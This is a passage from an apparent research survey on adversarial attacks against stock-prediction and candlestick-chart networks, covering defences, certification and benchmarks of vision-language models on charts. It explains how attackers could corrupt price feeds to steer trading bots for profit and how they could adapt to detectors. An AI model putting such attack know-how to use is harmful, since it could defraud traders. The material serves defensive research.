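Training lowers this total. For a share that rose, rᵢ is positive, so the network learns to rank it correctly despite the perturbation. For a share that fell, rᵢ is negative, so training raises the loss on the perturbed version and makes the network's ranking of that share unstable. Cheng and colleagues hoped this instability would make the network more sensitive to risky shares. The word "variational" refers to a second network, which generates varied perturbations from random hidden variables that represent different sources of risk.

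On Nasdaq shares in 2017, the method raised the total return of an existing ranking network from 44 to 59 per cent and its Sharpe ratio from 1.42 to 3.10. The worst daily loss fell from 6.4 to 3.3 per cent. The gains on New York and Chinese shares were smaller. Some of the Nasdaq improvement makes up for a poor starting point, since holding the whole market gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. The returns also leave out trading costs, which matter to someone who replaces five shares every day.

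Cheng and colleagues asked six research questions about returns, losses in a crisis, the choice of shares and the design of the method, but none about resistance to attack. The method may even make an attack easier, because it teaches the network to respond strongly to small changes in the data of losing shares, which an attacker might want to push up the list.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) used adversarial training to prepare networks for changes in the market. The networks learned to hedge an option, which means trading in the underlying share to offset the option's risk. The price paths came from simulators fitted to five large US shares, with 2008–2019 for training and 2024–2025 for testing. Combining two kinds of perturbation gave a lower risk than using either alone in all ten combinations of share and training scheme, although the benefit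 varied from share to share. This supports the idea that perturbed data helps when conditions change, but market shifts aren't chosen to exploit a network's weakest point, as an attack would be.

### Retraining a bot against a known attack

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), the conference version of their study of trading bots, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues tried to repair the networks they had attacked by retraining them. They added their universal perturbation to some of the training windows and kept the original labels. When perturbed windows made up 40 per cent of the data, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90 to around 70 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered prices also fell, from almost 70 to a little under 60 per cent. They concluded that this kind of training is unsuitable for trading models.

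Both rates have a baseline of about 50 per cent. If the retrained model still output "up" for about half of the unaltered windows, the attack now changed roughly 40 per cent of the "down" outputs to "up", compared with 86 per cent before. Retraining removed about half of the attack's effect, but also about half of the model's advantage over a coin toss.

The loss of accuracy supports the suspicion that the pattern works by imitating a real trend rather than by exploiting a quirk of the networks. A network that gives less weight to small trends would resist the pattern but also miss real trends of the same size, whereas removing a quirk should have reduced accuracy less. But the retraining may have been poor, and Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to predict at random. Retraining with random noise instead of the pattern, on the same share of windows, would show how much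 of the loss comes from the pattern.

Adversarial training raised accuracy by a point or two for Feng and colleagues but lowered it by about ten points for Nehemya and colleagues. The results are compatible because the two teams had different goals when tuning. Feng and colleagues chose the β and ε that performed best on validation data. They tried values as low as 0.001, which is almost ordinary training, so they could avoid any setting that hurt predictions. Nehemya and colleagues increased the share of perturbed windows to see how far the attack would weaken.

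Some time-series classifiers become more robust without losing accuracy on clean data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) retrained a network that helps operators at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, align crystals in the path of a particle beam. Its accuracy rose by up to 18.6 per cent under attack and did not fall on clean signals. Retraining also made the candlestick networks of Chen and colleagues somewhat harder to fool and slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs. In both cases the class is visible in the shape of the signal, whereas the evidence for a coming price move is faint and easy to train away.

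Nehemya and colleagues tested the retrained model on the same pattern they had used for retraining. They acknowledge that they did not let the attacker adapt and that this is unrealistic. A real attacker could compute a new pattern against the retrained network, so the 70 per cent fooling rate is better read as a minimum.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is meant to flag altered inputs without changing the price model. Nehemya and colleagues built two detectors and gave them a large advantage by training them on the exact pattern used in testing. One compared each window with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and the other used a neural network. In both training and testing, 10 per cent of the windows carried the pattern. The nearest-neighbour detector failed. The neural network caught more of the altered windows but raised many false alarms, and both detectors became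 worse over the following weeks.

A lack of data may partly explain the failure. The detectors were trained on the same 120 windows per share used to build the pattern, and only about a dozen of those carried it. Nehemya and colleagues argue more generally that a detector has to model normal prices, which is nearly as hard as predicting them. A slow detector would also delay a high-frequency trader.

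Luszczynski had even more trouble detecting the slope attacks. The published rates are consistent with a test on 72 real and 72 altered series, in which the detector classified 75 of the 144 correctly for the endpoint attack and 81 for the best-fit attack. Guessing would get about 72 right, give or take 12, so both results could be due to chance, even though the attacker had made no effort to evade the detector.

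The same kind of detector was right 93 per cent of the time on series from a generative network that Luszczynski trained to fool the forecaster. These series nearly all had the same shape, a steep rise followed by a drop, so they were easy to recognise. Luszczynski did not try adversarial training, for the practical reason that the usual software would have needed a separate file for every 100-day window.

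Other detectors look for traces that common attacks leave. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) split a series into slow and fast fluctuations, since gradient attacks often add fast, jagged changes. Their system then tries to identify the type of attack and chooses a classifier that has resisted similar attacks on similar data. They built it around seven standard attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could penalise jagged changes while computing the perturbation, and Luszczynski cites an existing attack that does this.

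*RobustFTS* reports the best published figures for a financial defence. Its method adds random noise in proportion to recent price swings, trains on perturbations within realistic market limits, and raises an alarm when several different networks disagree. This raised the paper's "robust prediction rate" from 12.4 to 73.2 per cent, while the forecast error on unaltered data grew by only 2 per cent. The alarm caught 89.4 per cent of attacks and went off on 5 per cent of normal inputs.

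A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a bot that makes a prediction every minute, because it would produce about 20 false alarms in a 390-minute US trading day. If an attacker altered one window in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real.

The disagreement alarm also depends on the networks failing in different ways. The late fusion that Ma tested similarly depends on one branch surviving the attack. But Nehemya and colleagues' patterns transferred almost completely between three types of network with the same inputs, and the alarm can't detect a mistake that all the networks share. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for a perturbation that fools every network at once. The abstract of *RobustFTS* leaves such adaptive attacks to further study.

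### Comparing price feeds

Nehemya and colleagues also propose a defence that requires no machine learning. A trader can collect the same prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. This comparison makes it easy to spot a four-cent change that would be nearly invisible in a single series. If only two feeds are available and they disagree, the trader can't tell which one is wrong, but with a third the trader can usually identify it by majority.

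Comparing prices from several brokers costs money, because the trader has to pay each one for data. It also takes time and loses some good data. Prices from brokers in different parts of the world arrive at slightly different moments, and even untampered feeds contain errors, so the trader has to tolerate small differences. If the tolerance is too tight, the bot will discard genuine prices, and if it is too loose, the four-cent change will go undetected. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk of an attack instead. A regulator is in a better position because it can take its time comparing many brokers' records afterwards.

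An attacker can adapt to this defence too, by keeping each change just below the tolerance or by corrupting several feeds. But unlike the other filters, the comparison puts a hard limit on the size of the change, and knowledge of the network does not help an attacker exceed it. The comparison cannot stop someone from moving the real price by trading, because every uncorrupted feed then reports the same price.

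Filtering also does not help if the prices are altered after the filter has checked them. Luszczynski describes malware that does this inside the prediction software. The user can detect the malware by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed software with the one the developers published. If a member of the development team planted it, the fingerprints will match, and only a review of the code would find the malware.

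### Proofs that no small change matters

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's output for a given input. It covers every attack within that budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks adapted to the defense.

For the toy model in the first section, the proof is one line. Its score, 2x₁ − 3x₂, was 0.1. If each return changes by at most δ, the score can fall by at most 5δ, so the output is guaranteed to stay "up" as long as δ is below 0.02 percentage points. For a deep network, a verification program has to work out the range of possible scores layer by layer. Computing that range exactly can take impractically long, while faster methods overestimate it, so they fail to certify some inputs that are safe.

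*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025) applied this approach to a network that sorts time series into types of anomaly. For each class and strength of disturbance, it reports the share of correctly classified series that provably keep their class. The same figures for a candlestick network would be more informative than an attack success rate, because they would show how much of each pattern is provably safe rather than what one particular attack found.

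Randomized smoothing gives weaker guarantees but works with almost any network. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) applied it to forecasts. In *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), Liu, Alpcan and colleagues applied it to anomaly detectors, which score each series and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

1. Make 1,000 copies of the series and add random noise to each.
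2. Run the detector on every copy and take the median score as the result.
3. Check how far the other scores are from the threshold.

If someone alters the series slightly, its noisy copies still cover almost the same region as the original's, so the median score can't move far. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the change has a total size of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. The new median can then be no lower than the 16th percentile of the scores for the original's noisy copies. If that percentile is above the threshold, no change of this size can stop the alarm. Because the percentiles are estimated from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

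Liu and colleagues extended the guarantee to dynamic time warping, a distance measure that stretches or shrinks two series slightly in time before comparing them. This measure would suit price feeds, where slightly late prices are a common and harmless error. The share of inputs that received any certificate ranged from 11 to nearly 100 per cent across detectors and datasets.

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. On a set of credit-card transactions, one of the smoothed detectors received certificates for 99.9 per cent of inputs. Smoothing also lowered its F1 score from an already poor 0.19 to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real anomalies without false alarms.

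These tests came closest to finance with the credit-card data, and none used share prices. Liu and colleagues cite *Multivariate Financial Time-Series Prediction With Certified Robustness* (2020), so the idea of certifying financial predictions is not new.

Smoothing would probably make a trading bot like those of Nehemya and colleagues much less accurate. A pattern that changes 25 prices by four cents each has a Euclidean size of 20 cents. The largest change that smoothing can guarantee against depends on the noise and on the share of noisy copies that give the same output. If 84 per cent agree, a guarantee against a 20-cent change requires noise with a standard deviation of 20 cents on every price. If only 60 per cent agree, it requires about 79 cents. Random noise of a few cents already changed about one output in six, so noise of 20 cents or more would hide most of what the bots had learned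 to detect.

Combining defences would make this easier. If a comparison of feeds limited every change to one cent, the total size over 25 prices would be at most 5 cents, and the noise needed would fall to a quarter. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, build a similar combination into the design of a forecaster. They treat the problem as a game in which the designer moves first and the attacker then chooses the most harmful change that a detector would miss. Because the attacker in this game adapts to the design, a design that does well doesn't rely on secrecy.

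Chart networks pose a further difficulty, because a certificate for an image does not cover the prices behind it. A proof about prices would have to cover both the rescaling of each window and the drawing of the chart. Fink and colleagues measured the robustness of their beam-signal network with attacks instead of proving it, because that network also rescales each window and verification tools need special treatment for that step.

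## The view that chart models have a more basic problem

A defence can only protect what a model has learned. If a model has learned almost nothing that predicts prices, its response to crafted noise is a secondary concern, because its output is little better than a guess even on unaltered input. Ma's gold-price networks, for example, scored close to chance without any attack.

Sceptics can also point to three 2026 studies of vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. These models were trained mostly on general images and text, and a trader can show them a chart without training them first. Two of the studies test whether the models can make a sensible forecast from a candlestick chart, and the third tests only whether they can read one.

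### Charts with a controlled future

With real prices, it is hard to tell whether a model uses the details of a chart. A breakout, in which the price leaves the range it has kept to for some time, usually comes at the end of a trend, so a model that recognises breakouts will give nearly the same answers as one that simply extends the trend.

Wang (2026) proves in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* that no score computed from ordinary charts and outcomes can reliably tell two such models apart. If the models disagree on one chart in a thousand, a test of 100 charts has at most a 10 per cent chance of including one of those charts. Any verdict based on the answers is therefore wrong at least 45 per cent of the time for at least one of the two models.

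Wang's solution is to control what follows each chart. (A martingale is a series whose expected future value is its present value, so its direction can't be predicted.) The charts come from public price records, usually show 60 bars, and omit names, dates and absolute prices. The model gives a probability that the price will rise over the next few bars. The benchmark has four parts:

- **No predictable direction.** Each chart counts once as followed by a rise and once as followed by a fall, so the best answer is always 50 per cent. Other versions simulate a future without drift, or balance rises and falls among charts with similar trends.
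- **One planted signal.** Two charts differ in one piece of evidence. For example, a program turns a breakout on high volume into a failed one by lowering the last close back into the range and shrinking the last volume bar.
- **Reversed trends.** The past trend continues in one set of charts, reverses in another, and has no relation to the outcome in a third.
- **Changed regimes.** The same local pattern appears in a trending, sideways or very volatile market. In the volatile one, a good model should decline to answer more often.

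Wang tested four commercial models and three open ones.

| Model | Trend bias with no predictable direction (points) | Planted-signal score | Gap between continuing and reversed trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 13 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
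| InternVL3-8B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Trend bias is the difference between the average probability of a rise that the models assign to the fifth of charts with the strongest past trend and the average they assign to the fifth with the weakest. It should be zero here because the direction was random. The models had no information about this, so a slight lean towards predicting that trends continue might be reasonable. But a gap of 32 points is far too large to justify this way, given how little even the best price models can predict.

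### Planted signals that models ignored or misread

The planted-signal score is the share of pairs in which the probability moved in the direction the trading rule implies, with ties counted as half. A model that ignores the signal scores 0.5. The open models scored about 0.5 and gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86 to 96 per cent of pairs. The commercial models changed their probability more often, but only 36 to 46 per cent of those changes were in the right direction.

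Much of this came from failed breakouts on low volume, where the last price movement is upward but the textbook rule predicts a fall. The pooled score on these pairs was 0.12. The models apparently followed the visible movement rather than the rule.

The signals were detectable, since a simple program that applies the rules ranked the planted charts with an AUROC of 0.96, and a vision-language model that Wang trained on such signals scored 0.91 on the pairs. A low score may not be a fault, because the rules may not work in real markets and ignoring them could be correct. That could justify the open models' low scores, but hardly those of the commercial models, whose outputs changed in response to the signals, mostly in the wrong direction.

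The edited charts also look somewhat artificial. A classifier could tell them from the unedited ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang therefore repeated the analysis with more weight on natural-looking charts. The pairwise scores barely changed, but the models' AUROC on planted signals fell from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so that measure depends heavily on how the charts are weighted.

A regression on the first two parts puts the influences on one scale. For a GPT-5.3 answer that starts at 50 per cent, a past trend one standard deviation stronger raises the probability of a rise to about 55 per cent, while a planted bullish signal lowers it to 48 per cent. The wording of the question can matter much more than either, even without an attacker. For InternVL3, switching between Wang's prompts could move a 50 per cent answer by up to 24 percentage points.

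The results on reversed trends confirm that the models depend on trend. The gap in the table is the AUROC when trends continue minus the AUROC when they reverse, so a model that ignores the trend would have a gap of zero. Training can remove the gap, but it can also make it negative. The model that scored 0.91 on the pairs had a gap of −0.47, which means it had learned to predict reversals. A recalibrated version had a gap of −0.02 and still scored 0.83 on the pairs.

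Wang gives scores for the changed regimes only for simple baselines, so it remains unknown whether vision-language models become more cautious in a volatile market. The rule-based program's AUROC was 0.66 in these regimes, compared with 0.96 on the planted signals. Even exact knowledge of the rules is much less useful when a pattern's meaning depends on the surrounding market.

### Thirty-day forecasts from two charts

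Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, tested vision-language models' forecasts against real outcomes. Each model received a daily and a weekly chart of the same share, each with up to 50 bars, and predicted the share's return over the next 30 trading days. The main test used the HS300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2023 to January 2025. The baseline was XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees and works from numbers rather than charts.

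The last two columns below follow from the published counts. The constant answer is "down" for every share.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of always "down" (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.04 |
| Qwen | 52.3 | 56.3 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.2 | 52.0 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost | 50.9 | 52.1 | 0.00 |
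| GPT-5 mini | 49.6 | 52.0 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 52.0 | −0.02 |

Only two models did better than always answering "down", and one of them by less than half a point. The baseline differs between rows because the models were not all tested on the same dates. Judging by the counts, most models were tested on about 16 forecast dates, Claude Sonnet on 11 and Qwen on 8. With so few dates, the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet's lead may be luck.

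Hu and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku was the best at identifying shares that fell persistently. It predicted a fall 73 per cent of the time, which would produce that result even if its predictions were unrelated to the charts.

In one contrary result, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predicted returns for S&P 500 shares had an average correlation of 0.09 with the actual returns. That would be valuable to a fund that trades hundreds of shares. However, each chart's header shows the share's symbol and the date, and Google released the model after the test period had ended, so some predictions may have drawn on outcomes in its training data. Hu and colleagues checked for this only by comparing two versions of GPT-4o, which performed about equally well.

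The models' forecasts also seemed to depend little on the 30-day horizon in the prompt. Hu and colleagues report that nearly all forecasts matched 5-day returns more closely than 30-day returns, but their example is weak because Claude Sonnet's average correlation was 0.047 at 5 days and 0.042 at 30 days, and the 30-day figure was steadier.

### Reading a chart without forecasting

A model that reads charts correctly can still forecast poorly, because a chart may not contain the information needed to predict future prices. In *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026; not either of the Zhang teams discussed earlier) tested chart reading separately from forecasting by asking only questions that can be answered from the chart. Their benchmark, FinKLineBench, has 1,200 questions of 138 types. The simplest are about the colour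 of a bar or the position of a panel, and the hardest require combining several events and calculations.

They also trained Fin-Thinker, a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B that writes and runs code while it works. The code can crop a region, match dates across panels or compute an average, and the model receives the output before its next step. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

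| Model | Visual details | Dates and panels | Financial patterns | Combined reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.2 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 41.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.3 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with code | 50.8 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Fin-Thinker | 97.7 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 14.3 | 53.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score among the models that answered directly. It recognised the bars well enough but often failed to interpret them together. Access to code did not help the untrained Qwen model. Its code ran successfully only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for Fin-Thinker's.

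The comparison favours Fin-Thinker because it had trained on 32,184 worked examples covering 77 of the 138 question types, and the commercial models had no access to code. Fin-Thinker still answered 50 per cent of questions correctly on types absent from its training. GPT-5.6, used as the judge, rated only 43 per cent of Fin-Thinker's answers as both correct and backed by evidence from the chart. Its ratings agreed with those of human reviewers in 97 per cent of audited cases.

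These scores matter for attack research because most attacks on pattern labels assume the model reads the pattern correctly on a clean chart. If a model gets two-thirds of pattern questions wrong on clean charts, an attack can cause new errors only on the remaining third. The scores may also become outdated quickly. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 itself, and the other two studies tested even older models.

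### Damage that nobody designed

Charts also reach models as blurred photographs, faded scans and poor screenshots. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how such damage affects models that answer questions about general charts, such as bar and line charts. They used ten kinds of visual damage, including blur, fading, speckles and warping, and had 42 people set three levels of severity. At the easy level, at least 90 per cent of them could still answer a question about the chart. The middle level was the one at which people most often succeeded, and the hard level was the most severe at which anyone did.

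| Model | Accuracy, undamaged (%) | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 16.6 |

The two general models lost 2 or 3 points on charts with damage that hardly affects human readers, while ChartInstruct, which specialises in charts, lost 28. Good accuracy on clean charts is therefore a poor guide to performance on damaged ones, much as it was to robustness in Ma's attacks.

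Robustness to blur still differs from robustness to adversarial noise, because blur is visible and does not depend on the network's weights. Blur is the first concern for someone who photographs a screen and uploads the picture. A program that draws its own charts from a price feed is normally exposed to neither blur nor adversarial noise, so the prices are the only likely point of attack.

Moured and colleagues also replaced the charts with black images. The four models they tested still answered 8 to 18 per cent of questions correctly, either from clues in the question or from memory. It would help to run the same check on the forecasts of Hu and colleagues by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro only the share's symbol and the date. If the correlation stayed at 0.09, the charts would have contributed nothing.

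### Chart networks that do predict returns

The main objection to the sceptics is that general vision-language models are the wrong models to judge by. In a 2023 journal article, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu trained smaller networks directly on returns, using US shares from 1993 to 2000, and tested them on data from 2001 to 2019. Their strategy buys the tenth of shares with the highest predicted probability of a rise and bets against the lowest tenth. BSIC, a student investment club, lists Sharpe ratios of 7.2, 6.8 and 4.9 for networks given 5, 20 and 60 days of prices, with every share weighted equally.

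Those ratios are for positions held for a week. For monthly trading in the 2020 working paper, LeCompte's *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis* gives a best ratio of 2.5 before costs, and 0.6 when larger companies are weighted more heavily. The networks predicted the direction correctly only 52 to 53 per cent of the time.

Such a small edge can be worth a lot when it applies to many shares. A model that is right on 52 per cent of equal-sized bets gains an average of 4 per cent of a typical price move per bet. Over N independent bets a year, its Sharpe ratio is about 0.04 × √N, which is 1.3 for 1,000 bets. Near-chance accuracy on individual shares is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless, although it is a reason to doubt anyone who uses the model to trade a single share.

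The result has held up in later data. In their 2026 study of similar charts, Chen and colleagues retrained the 20-day network by the original procedure and obtained a Sharpe ratio of 4.46. This is lower than the original 6.8, but with 25 years of weekly returns the margin of error is only about 0.4 either way. The strategy earned 61 per cent a year before trading costs and 29 per cent after. Liu and Zheng trained a different chart network on Chinese shares and found positive returns from 2021 to 2025, which remained statistically significant after costs of 0.1 per cent per trade. *Predicting Stock Market Trends Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in a student journal, also reports that chart networks beat simple momentum and reversal strategies on US shares.

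Some of the sceptics' objections still hold. Most of the profit comes from shares in small companies, which are expensive to trade, and the assumed trading costs of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent may be too low for some of them. The models' skill may also be narrow. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that their retrieval model finds shares that investors have just sold too heavily and which then partly recover.

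### Steering a model that has no skill

An attack can also do harm without destroying good predictions, contrary to the assumption behind the sceptical argument. A bot that guesses at random still places trades, and someone who controls the guesses can profit from them. Suppose such a bot buys 10,000 dollars' worth of shares whenever its model outputs "up". An attacker who triggers the purchase and sells the bot the shares at 0.2 per cent above the fair price makes 20 dollars each time.

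Predictive skill offers little protection against this. A model that is right 52 per cent of the time, on shares that typically move by 2 per cent, earns an average of about 8 dollars per 10,000-dollar trade before costs. A successful attack at a 20-dollar markup costs more than the model expects to earn on that trade. Attacks can also raise costs by making a bot trade more often.

A sceptic can argue that the owner of a bot without skill should switch it off, which also stops the attacker. This is good advice if the owner knows the model has no skill, but owners often don't know. A robustness test has a clear purpose for a model that does have skill.

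### How to show that an attack destroys skill

Almost every study so far shows either a model with a convincing trading record or a successful attack. Chen and colleagues provide a useful template for combining them, because they measured trading returns on altered charts without retraining the models. Removing the volume bars lowered the Sharpe ratio of the retrained network from 4.46 to 3.86. Flipping the charts from left to right took their own model from 6.37 to −0.45. Neither change is an attack, but the same procedure would work for one:

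1. Show that the model earns money after costs on later prices, with no filter that depends on the future.
2. Alter only prices that were already known at the time of each decision, within a budget stated in per cent of price, and redraw the charts. The attack may push against the model's own output but must not use later returns.
3. Trade on the altered charts, but calculate profits from the true prices.
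4. Repeat the test with random price changes of the same size.

If the Sharpe ratio fell from 4 to near zero under attack but hardly moved under random changes, the model would have had skill that the attack removed. A ratio far below zero would be even clearer evidence of skill, because reversing a ranking loses money consistently only if the original ranking contained information. A model without skill would have a ratio near zero before costs, however many of its outputs the attack reversed.

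The share-price networks of Nehemya and colleagues come closest, since the attack cut their accuracy from about 67 per cent to around chance. But the study didn't measure profits after costs. Its 67 per cent is also well above the 52 or 53 per cent of Jiang and colleagues, so it would be worth checking whether the result holds for other shares and years.

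## Does a small change leave the correct class unchanged?

An attack success rate counts a changed output as an error, which is correct only if the perturbed input still belongs to its original class. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a trading bot to buy. But if the perturbation changes the correct class, a tester who assumes it hasn't will count correct answers as failures, and adversarial training will teach the network wrong labels because it keeps the original ones.

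In the candlestick attacks, a perturbed Morning Star stopped looking like one, so its original label may no longer have been correct. The problem takes a different form for outcome labels.

### One tick and an engulfing pattern

Suppose a rulebook for the Bullish Engulfing pattern requires that, after a falling trend, the second bar opens below the first bar's close and closes above the first bar's open. Suppose also that the tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows, is one cent.

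| | Open ($) | High ($) | Low ($) | Close ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bar (black) | 50.40 | 50.52 | 49.95 | 50.10 |
| Second bar (white) | 50.08 | 50.41 | 50.00 | 50.41 |

The second bar opens two cents below the first bar's close and closes one cent above the first bar's open, so the bars form a Bullish Engulfing pattern. If the last close drops by one tick to 50.40, it equals the first bar's open, and the pattern is gone. The change is 0.02 per cent of the price, slightly less than the average change in the attacks on trading bots. A network is then right to stop outputting "Bullish Engulfing", but this counts as a successful attack, and a network that wrongly keeps its old output looks robust.

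Under some rulebooks, bodies that are exactly level also count, so the pattern would still hold after this tick and fail at the next one. A trader would reasonably object that nobody cares about a single cent, and that the idea of engulfing is vaguer than any rule. If so, neither answer is much of an error on a chart this close to the boundary, and such charts should count for little in a measure of robustness.

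A tester can avoid changing the correct class by choosing charts where the pattern holds by a wider margin than the attack can remove. Suppose the second bar's body extends ten cents past the first's at each end, and the attack moves each price by at most four cents. Each gap can then shrink by at most eight cents, so the second body still covers the first. As long as the trend and the colours of the bars also stay the same, any change in the output is a real failure.

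### Rerunning the labelling rule

A rule-based program labeled the candlestick charts, so it can label them again after the attack. The tester runs it on every perturbed series and compares the new label with the network's prediction.

| | Network keeps its output | Network changes its output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule gives the same class | correct | real failure |
| Rule gives a new class | missed change | correct only if it matches the new class |

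An attack's success rate can be misleading if the attack also changes the correct class of some charts. Suppose an attack on 1,000 correctly classified charts changes the network's output on 640 of them, a success rate of 64 per cent. The labelling rule assigns a new class to 350 of the altered charts, including 300 of those 640. The network therefore failed on 340 of the 650 charts that kept their class, or 52 per cent. It also kept its original output on 50 charts whose class had changed, and the ordinary count treats those errors as successes for the network.

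The check requires prices as well as images. The engulfing rule compares opening and closing prices, but these series are often rescaled separately before they enter the network, so the tester has to keep the original scale of each one. Chen and Tsai's trend rule also uses a threshold computed from other windows, and this threshold should stay fixed during the attack.

Where no labelling program exists, experts can judge whether the class has changed. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that diagnoses heart rhythms from electrical recordings, and changed its diagnosis on 74 per cent of the traces it had classified correctly. They then showed 250 pairs of original and altered traces to two medical specialists, who judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. This is good evidence that nearly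 all of the network's new diagnoses were wrong, but nobody has run an equivalent test for candlesticks.

A limit on the size of the change can't replace such a check. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports that, in a set of motion-sensor recordings, some series from different classes were within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other. Standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70 per cent of the series. A budget that large could therefore allow a real change of class. The attacks didn't necessarily cause one, because they move a series in whatever direction affects the network most, and that direction may not lead to a genuine example of another class.

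In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) call an altered series valid only if it keeps its true class. They also found that adversarial training with ordinary distance limits can make a network less accurate on real data. They address this by keeping the statistical features of the altered series close to those of the original. This may work for sensor readings, but it would not protect an engulfing pattern, because lowering one close by a cent can break the pattern while changing the average of ten closes by only a tenth of a cent.

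### Outcome labels and a recorded future

An outcome label has to come from the original prices, because rerunning the labeling rule on altered prices can give the wrong class. Suppose the last close in a window is 50.00 dollars and the close five trading days later is 50.03, so Liu and Zheng's label is "up". If an attacker adds four cents to the last close in the data feed, the rule would compare 50.03 with 50.04 and return "down", even though the true price rose.

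A corrupted feed leaves the correct class unchanged, because false data sent to one bot doesn't alter what the market does next (unless the bot's own trades are large enough to move it). A real change in past prices is harder to judge. If someone had bought shares and pushed the last close up by four cents, the next five days might have gone differently, so the recorded outcome may not give the correct class. The best available standard is the probability of a rise given the changed prices.

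A small change to the input may justifiably move the chance of a price rise across 50 per cent. An ideal forecaster might put it at 51 per cent before the change and 49 per cent after, so its prediction would switch from "up" to "down" without any error. Price models make most of their predictions near 50 per cent, so many flips could be of this kind.

Price histories are too short to reliably distinguish a probability of 51 per cent from one of 49 per cent. A tester would need about 10,000 independent windows of each kind, and 10,000 trading days is about 40 years. Large jumps are much easier to judge. If a four-cent change moves a network's probability from 51 to 95 per cent, a few dozen past windows that resemble the altered one would be enough to show that the confidence is unfounded.

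Tests on outcome labels should therefore report how far the probability moved as well as whether the class changed. Simulated future prices with no drift, like those in Wang's benchmark, would also help, because the true chance of a rise stays at about 50 per cent however the attacker changes past prices.

### One change in four units

Studies state their perturbation budgets in units that can't be converted into each other. This problem arises, for example, when a 10-cent change to one price of a 50-dollar share is drawn in black and white on a chart 61 pixels high.

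| Unit | Calm window, range of $1 | Volatile window, range of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Per cent of price | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the window's range | 10% | 1% |
| Rows of pixels | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Grey levels, per altered pixel | 255 | 255, if any pixel changes |

The same change is large in one window and may be too small for the network to detect in the other. Grey levels are the least suitable unit for a budget. Redrawing a black-and-white chart either leaves a pixel unchanged or changes it by the full 255 levels, so no price change corresponds to the fractions of a grey level that Ma used as budgets on gold charts. If an image shows indicators as shades of grey, a price change can produce smaller changes in grey level, but one price usually affects several cells by different amounts.

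The dollar value of the orders needed to move a price depends on the orders other traders have placed. To raise the price of a $50 stock by ten cents, a buyer has to buy all the shares offered in between. If 300 shares are for sale at each one-cent step, that takes about 3,000 shares, or $150,000. If 5,000 shares are for sale at each step, the same change on the chart takes about $2.5 million.

A change that looks small in rescaled units can be very large in dollars. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked three networks that forecast Google's next opening price from 60 days of prices and volumes. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM raised the forecast error by 13 to 16 per cent, and a many-step attack raised it by 27 to 35 per cent. They describe the added noise as imperceptible. Their published forecasts suggest that they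 rescaled prices to a 0-to-1 range over the five years of data, when the share rose from roughly 500 to 1,500 dollars. A budget of 0.2 would then be about 200 dollars, or at least 13 per cent of the price, compared with a few cents for the patterns that fooled the trading bots.

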